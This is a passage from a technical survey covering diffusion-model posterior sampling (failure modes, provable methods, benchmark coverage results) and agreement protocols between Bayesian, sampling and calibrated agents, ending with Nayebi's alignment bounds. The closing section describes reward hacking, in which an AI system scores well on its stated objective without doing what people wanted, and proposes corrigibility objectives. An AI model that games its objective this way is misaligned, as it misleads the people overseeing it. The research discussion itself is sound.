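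Other methods replace the unknown clean image with a bell curve that has the right mean and spread. At the noisy value 0, this gives 0.8, which is much closer. But a bell curve has only one peak, so it can't match the pixel's two-peaked distribution. *When, why, and how do diffusion posterior samplers fail?* (Burns and Fridovich-Keil, 2026) finds that these methods tend to commit too early to one cluster of the prior. They can then give the clusters the wrong weights, or produce images from clusters that the measurement rules out. DPS can also produce images that fit the measurement but are implausible under the prior. These failures can occur even when the measurement is linear and the posterior has a single peak, if the prior has several.

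Another approach is to train a second network to learn the correct guidance term. *Conditional Diffusion Guidance under Hard Constraint* (Guo, Tang and Xu, 2026) does this for conditions that every sample must satisfy. Its bound on the sampler's error depends on how accurately the network learns the term, so the difficulty is now in training that network.

### Methods that converge to the posterior

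Sequential Monte Carlo reweights and copies partial samples, called particles, as it does for language models. It converges to the posterior as the number of particles grows, but if one-way functions exist, polynomially many particles are not enough for Gupta and colleagues' prior.

Jiao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Provable diffusion-based posterior sampling for linear inverse problems via DDIM*, avoid particles by splitting the measurement into independent directions. While the sampler's noise in a direction exceeds the measurement's error, their method uses the measured value with enough added noise to match the sampler's noise level. After that, it relies mainly on the prior. They prove that the samples converge to the posterior as the steps become finer, assuming exact scores, but they don't bound the number of steps. If one-way functions exist, Gupta and colleagues' theorem rules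 out a polynomial bound that holds for every prior and tolerates small errors in the score.

### Conditions that make sampling fast

Gupta and colleagues concede that their prior is not very "nice" and that real images may be easier. It helps if the prior is *log-concave*, meaning that the logarithm of its density curves downward everywhere, as a bell curve's does. Such a prior has no separate clusters. A program can then use *Langevin dynamics*, which repeatedly takes small random steps guided by the posterior's score for clean images, the one that is easy to compute.

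Langevin dynamics is sensitive to errors in the score because it may reach regions where the network had little training data. Xun, Gupta and Price (2025), in *Posterior Sampling by Combining Diffusion Models with Annealed Langevin Dynamics*, start from an ordinary diffusion sample and introduce the measurement gradually, adding a lot of extra noise to it at first and then less. They prove that this takes polynomial time for strongly log-concave priors with smooth scores, if the average fourth power of the score error is small enough.

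Real images form clusters, so Xun and colleagues also consider priors that are nearly log-concave only near a typical image. The algorithm then needs a rough first estimate of the image. In a simplified version of the one-way function prior, an estimate within a distance of 1/3 is enough to identify s, and the rest is easy. This suggests that the hard part of posterior sampling may be finding the right region.

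An older reconstruction method can supply the estimate from the same measurement. Xun and colleagues then guarantee a small error, but not a correct posterior sample. If any algorithm can recover the image to within a distance r, theirs gets within 2r with nearly the same probability. For the license plate, it might return a 3 and never show that an 8 was also possible.

The speed of conditioning also depends on the form of the evidence. Moitra and colleagues show that conditioning is always fast if the evidence multiplies each image's probability by exp(v · x) for some vector v, for example by doubling it for each extra unit of brightness. At noise level σ, the new score at x is v plus the old score at x + σ²v. *The tractability landscape of diffusion alignment* (Moitra, Risteski and Rohatgi, 2026) extends this to evidence whose log-likelihood is a convex function of a few combined quantities,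 with a running time exponential only in the number of those quantities. This result doesn't cover an ordinary measurement with Gaussian error, whose log-likelihood is concave because it favors images close to the reading.

The same paper shows that concave cases become tractable if the program moves samples instead of reweighting them, but the resulting distribution is no longer a posterior. In one example, the prior has two equal peaks at −2 and 2, and the evidence favors values near 2. Bayes' rule leaves about 11% of the probability in the left peak. Moving the samples shifts the whole left peak to 0, where the prior had almost no weight, and keeps half the probability there.

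### Tests against a known posterior

Researchers often judge these methods by image quality, which is weak evidence that the samples follow the posterior. In Jiao and colleagues' tests on enlarging photographs of faces, averaging four samples brought the result closer to the original but worsened its score on a standard measure of realism.

In *A Statistical Benchmark for Diffusion Posterior Sampling Algorithms*, Zach, Haouchat and Unser (2025) tested DPS, DiffPIR and DPnP on artificial signals of 64 numbers, with independent steps from one number to the next. For these signals, *Gibbs sampling*, which redraws some variables at a time while holding the others fixed, is fast and accurate. One test measured *coverage*: a region meant to contain the true signal 90% of the time should do so for about 90% of the measurements. If the figure is lower, the samples are too concentrated, and if it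 is higher, they are too spread out.

The table gives results for deblurring. "Extra error" is the typical increase in squared error over the Gibbs estimate when each method averages its samples. In the last two columns, some steps are exactly zero.

| Method | Coverage, Gaussian steps | Extra error | Coverage, some zero steps | Extra error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gibbs sampling | 89% | 0 | 90% | 0 |
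| DPS | 0% | 3% | 100% | 169% |
| DiffPIR | 0% | 2% | 100% | 29% |
| DPnP | 12% | 2% | 100% | 48% |

With Gaussian steps, all three methods find nearly the best estimate but are far too confident in it. Gibbs sampling handles the same posteriors easily, so computational hardness can't be the reason. The trained network can't be the reason either, because replacing it with a nearly exact denoiser left the coverage of DPS and DiffPIR at 0%. The remaining explanations are the guidance approximations and their settings, which Zach and colleagues tuned for the accuracy of the average. That tuning may have hurt coverage.

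*PosteriorBench* (Yao, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) compared eight methods on four physics problems, such as inferring the permeability of underground rock from a few wells. Its reference posteriors came from slow methods such as rejection sampling. Across the four problems, the lowest error in the posterior mean ranged from 6% to 14%, and the lowest error in the standard deviation from 20% to 41%. No method was best on all four problems. On a problem about light passing through layered material, a classical method that uses no diffusion model had the lowest error in both the mean and the standard deviation.

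Yao and colleagues also varied the guidance weight of one diffusion method on a problem with sparse sensors. The best weight generally rose as the measurements became more precise, as theory predicts. But the weight that gave the most accurate mean differed from the one that gave the most accurate standard deviation. Stronger guidance made the samples fit the measurements better but often made them too similar to one another, so tuning for a close fit may produce error bars that are too small.

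## Agents that exchange opinions with limited computation

An agent can condition on another agent's opinion, just as it can on a measurement, because the opinion depends on what the other agent knows. In 1976 Robert Aumann proved that if two agents have the same prior and their opinions about an event are *common knowledge*, then those opinions are equal. Common knowledge means that each agent knows the other's opinion, each knows that the other knows it, and so on without end.

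To prove this, let C be everything that is common knowledge between Alice and Bob, including the fact that Alice gives the event probability p and Bob gives it probability q. Alice would give the event probability p whatever she had privately observed, as long as C held. The average over her possible observations, which is the probability of the event given C, is therefore also p. By the same argument for Bob, the probability given C is q, so p = q.

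Suppose Alice and Bob both use Laplace's rule to predict a coin of unknown bias, and each has privately watched eight flips. Alice saw seven heads, so she puts the probability of heads on the next flip at (7 + 1) / (8 + 2) = 80%. Bob saw three heads and puts it at 40%. When Alice announces 80%, Bob works out that she saw seven heads, pools all 16 flips, and replies (10 + 1) / (16 + 2), or 61%. From this Alice infers that he saw three heads, and she moves to 61% too.

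An opinion usually reveals less than this, so the agents may have to keep taking turns. John Geanakoplos and Heraklis Polemarchakis showed in 1982 that the agents always agree eventually if the number of possible states of the world is finite. But the conversation might last as long as it would take to exchange everything they know. If a state consists of n bits, Bayes' rule may also require a sum over 2^n states, which could make each update intractable. *The Complexity of Agreement* (Aaronson, 2005) examines both problems.

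### A limit on the number of messages

Aaronson requires only approximate agreement, meaning that the two agents' opinions differ by at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ under their shared prior. He proves that they need at most 1 / (δε²) messages.

Let a be the opinion Alice announces and b Bob's opinion after hearing it. Bob now knows a as well as his own data, so over all the cases in which Alice would announce a, his new opinion averages a. It follows that

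average of b² = average of a² + average of (b − a)²

If a and b still differ by more than ε with probability at least δ, the last term is more than δε². The same holds when Bob replies. Each message therefore raises the average squared opinion by more than δε² until the agents agree. Opinions lie between 0 and 1, so this average can't exceed 1, and there can be at most 1 / (δε²) such messages.

The limit is 64 messages when ε and δ are both 1/4, 1,000 when both are 0.1, and a million when both are 0.01. It doesn't depend on how many bits each agent knows. More data can prolong the conversation only by changing the agents' opinions, and those changes are limited because opinions stay between 0 and 1.

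Agents can also agree without finding the right answer. Suppose a table contains a random number between 0 and 1 for every pair of n-bit strings, and Alice knows the first string of some pair while Bob knows the second. To estimate the entry for that pair to within 0.1, they would have to exchange a number of bits proportional to n. But they already agree before exchanging any bits, because each expects the entry to be about 1/2.

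Aaronson points out that this hardly resembles human argument. Suppose Bob thinks there is a 5% chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice replies that she thinks the chance is 90%. If they are Bayesians with a shared prior, she should expect his next estimate to be 90% on average, rather than the 10% or 15% he might offer to be polite.

The limit still holds, up to a constant factor, if each message is only two bits long. Each agent reports whether their opinion is well above, well below or close to that of an imaginary listener who hears the conversation but has no data. Aaronson's proof allows up to 3,072 / (δε²) messages, or about 197,000 when ε and δ are 1/4, though he didn't try to reduce the constant. He also constructs cases in which announcing opinions in turn takes almost 1/ε² messages, while two short, deliberately noisy messages are enough. His best lower bound for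 all protocols grows only in proportion to log(1/ε), so agreement could require much less communication.

### Imitating Bayesians by sampling

To handle the second objection, Aaronson gives the agents two subroutines. One computes the quantity they are discussing for any given state of the world. The other samples from either agent's posterior distribution given only that agent's initial data. The second is a substantial assumption because, if one-way functions exist, it can't be implemented efficiently for some samplable priors.

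Alice can estimate her initial opinion by averaging over samples. Updating it is harder, because she has no subroutine for sampling given the messages. She therefore prepares a tree of samples before the conversation:

1. She draws K samples of what Bob might know, given her own data.
2. For each of these, she draws K samples of what that Bob would think she might know. She continues in this way, with one level for each message.
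3. When a message arrives, she weights each sample by the probability that Bob would have sent that message in that situation, and takes the weighted average.

Both agents also add a little random noise to every message. Without the noise, a message could depend on whether an opinion was just above or just below a threshold, and determining which could take exponentially many samples. Ideal Bayesians who add this noise still agree within 2 / (δε²) messages.

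For this method, Aaronson requires that a referee with unlimited computing power, who sees the agents' data and the whole conversation, can hardly distinguish the agents from perfect Bayesians. Agreement alone would be a poor test, because two agents who ignored their evidence and always answered 1/3 would agree at once.

The number of subroutine calls doesn't depend on n, for the same reason that a poll of 1,000 voters is about as accurate in India as in Iceland. But the tree has about K^R samples, where R is the number of messages, and K has to be enormous because errors grow from level to level. When ε and δ are both 1/2, R is 16. Aaronson calculates that the agents then need more than 2^36,864 subroutine calls, a number with about 11,000 digits. When both are 1/4, the same formula gives a number with about seven million digits.

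Aaronson expects that better analysis could reduce the exponent, and that real agents can sample from distributions conditioned on at least some messages. He concludes that complexity is not a major barrier to agreement. His theorem supports this well for communication, but for computation it shows only that the running time need not grow with the amount of data, and nobody could run the simulation.

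He thinks the main problem is the shared prior. Physics and biology give no reason to expect people to have one, and he doubts that mathematics can supply it. Solomonoff's prior depends on an arbitrary choice of machine, and it is also unclear why all rational agents should use that prior rather than a time-limited version.

### Calibration in place of Bayes' rule

*Tractable Agreement Protocols* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2024) does not assume a shared prior. In its main example, each day a doctor and a computer model see different information about a patient. They take turns predicting the outcome until their predictions are within ε of each other, and then they learn what happened.

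The doctor and the model must both satisfy *conversation calibration*. For example, across all the days on which the doctor predicted 40% in one round and the model predicted 70% in the next, the outcome must have occurred 70% of the time. The same must hold for every round and every pair of consecutive predictions, including those where the doctor responds to the model.

A Bayesian with a correct prior meets this condition automatically, and is also calibrated given the entire conversation. Collina and colleagues require much less. If predictions are multiples of 10%, there are only 121 pairs to check in each round, whereas ten messages can form about 26 billion different conversations. Their algorithm uses past outcomes to turn any predictive model into an approximately calibrated partner in polynomial time. The algorithm can't calibrate the doctor, so the theorem must assume the doctor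 is calibrated too.

This is enough to recover Aaronson's bound, with squared error in place of the average squared opinion. On the days in the example, the doctor's 40% has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.6² + 0.3 × 0.4² = 0.30, and the model's 70% has an average squared error of 0.7 × 0.3² + 0.3 × 0.7² = 0.21. The difference, 0.09, is the square of the gap between the two predictions. If the parties are still more than ε apart on a fraction δ of all days, each round reduces the average squared error of their predictions by at least δε². They therefore agree within 1 / (δε²) rounds on all but a fraction δ of days.

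| Agents | Shared prior | Guarantee covers | Messages if ε = δ = 0.1 | Computation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal Bayesians | Required | A single conversation | 1,000 | Sums over up to 2^n states |
| Sampling agents | Required | A single conversation | 2,000 | Independent of n, but astronomical |
| Calibrated agents | Not required | Most days in a long series | 1,000 | Polynomial |

This calibration, like that of logical inductors, concerns averages over many questions. The guarantee does not cover a single argument about extraterrestrial life, or a series of questions whose outcomes never become known. Collina and colleagues can extend it to a single conversation only for Bayesians who share a correct prior.

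Calibrated opinions can also be far from the exact posterior. In the problem of the coin and the pseudorandom generator, two agents who always answer 1/2 are calibrated and agree immediately, although the exact posterior is almost always close to 0 or 1.

If the doctor only has to choose a treatment, the parties can name the action they think best. They reach agreement within 1 / (δε) rounds, where ε is the loss in expected benefit that each would accept. With ε and δ at 0.1, the limit is 100 rounds, however many outcomes are possible. Exchanging numerical predictions for 20 possible outcomes could take 20,000 rounds.

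### Agreement without the right answer

Two agents can agree on an estimate that doesn't use all the information they have between them. Suppose Alice and Bob each see the result of a different fair coin flip and want to estimate the probability that the two results match. Each answers 1/2, so they agree immediately, even though their combined observations determine whether the results match. *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024) lists as open questions when agents can agree efficiently and when the estimate they agree on is approximately correct.

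*Collaborative Prediction* (2025) gives a partial answer, again using calibration. Its *weak learning* condition requires, roughly, that whenever the combined data would improve a prediction, one party's data alone would improve it at least a little. When this condition holds, reaching agreement pools the parties' information. The matching coins violate the condition because neither coin is useful alone. *Optimal Networks for Agentic Information Aggregation* (2026) reports that later protocols of this kind perform comparably to a restricted class of policies that use both parties' data, even though neither party shares its raw data.

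*Computationally Efficient Collaborative Communication Via Regularity-Based Coarsening* (2026) proves that this condition holds only in problems that the parties could solve with a fixed number of bits, and offers a protocol with weaker assumptions. It also describes simple problems in which agents who keep naming the action they think best exchange arbitrarily many bits before they agree.

### Many objectives and different priors

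Nayebi (2026), in *Intrinsic Barriers and Practical Pathways for Human-AI Alignment*, applies agreement theory to the problem of getting AI systems to act on human values. In his model, N agents, some human and some AI, have to agree to within ε on M objectives, such as honesty or privacy, and may start with different priors. He proves that in the worst case this takes at least on the order of

M × N² × log(1/ε)

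bits, even for agents with unlimited computing power. Nayebi concludes that encoding all human values is intractable, and that people should agree on a short list.

With 1,000 objectives, 100 agents, ε = 0.01 and a constant of 1, the formula gives about 66 million bits, or eight megabytes, which is manageable. The amount becomes unmanageable only if the number of objectives, M, is astronomically large, for example if every possible state of the world needs its own objective. The theorem doesn't settle whether human values require that many objectives.

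Agreement among N agents doesn't always require communication proportional to N². The proof in an earlier version, *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment* (Nayebi, 2025), counts the communication within each pair of agents separately, which gives the factor N². But Aaronson's upper bound for agents who share a prior grows only in proportion to N if they can all communicate through one central agent.

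Different priors can cost far more. Nayebi considers agents who first construct a common prior in a particular way, and whose beliefs each message bit can change by only a limited factor. The lower bound then becomes

M × N² × (D × ν + log(1/ε))

where D is the number of possible states and ν measures how far apart the priors are. A state of 300 bits makes D about 2 × 10^90. Aaronson's bound doesn't depend on the amount of data because it assumes a shared prior, and building one from scratch can bring that dependence back. But the lower bound covers only this class of protocols. Calibrated agents avoid constructing a common prior, at the price of needing many questions with known outcomes.

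Nayebi extends Aaronson's sampling trees for agents with limited computation. With two agents, one task, a shared prior and ε = δ = 1/2, his general formula gives about 10^(10^13) subroutine calls. Aaronson's analysis of two agents gives roughly 10^11,097 for the same tolerances. Both numbers are upper bounds for particular methods, so agreement may be possible with fewer calls.

Nayebi proves a lower bound for sampling trees. If two priors differ by a small amount ν, the agents may need about 1/ν samples to notice. With D states, a difference of e^-D may take about e^D samples, which is about 10^43 for 100 states. He infers that *reward hacking*, in which an AI system scores well on its stated objective without doing what people wanted, is inevitable somewhere in a large state space. The theorem supports the narrower claim that random sampling will miss rare disagreements, but it doesn't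 show that an AI system will find and exploit them.

Nayebi advises testing the situations where mistakes would be most harmful instead of covering every situation evenly. The 2025 version also identifies cases where agreement is easier to reach, such as when the task space is small or agents can sample their posteriors efficiently. In a follow-up paper, he proposes a short list of objectives for *corrigibility*, an AI system's willingness to let people correct it or switch it off. He ranks these objectives above task performance so that the system never sacrifices people's ability to switch it off for a better result.
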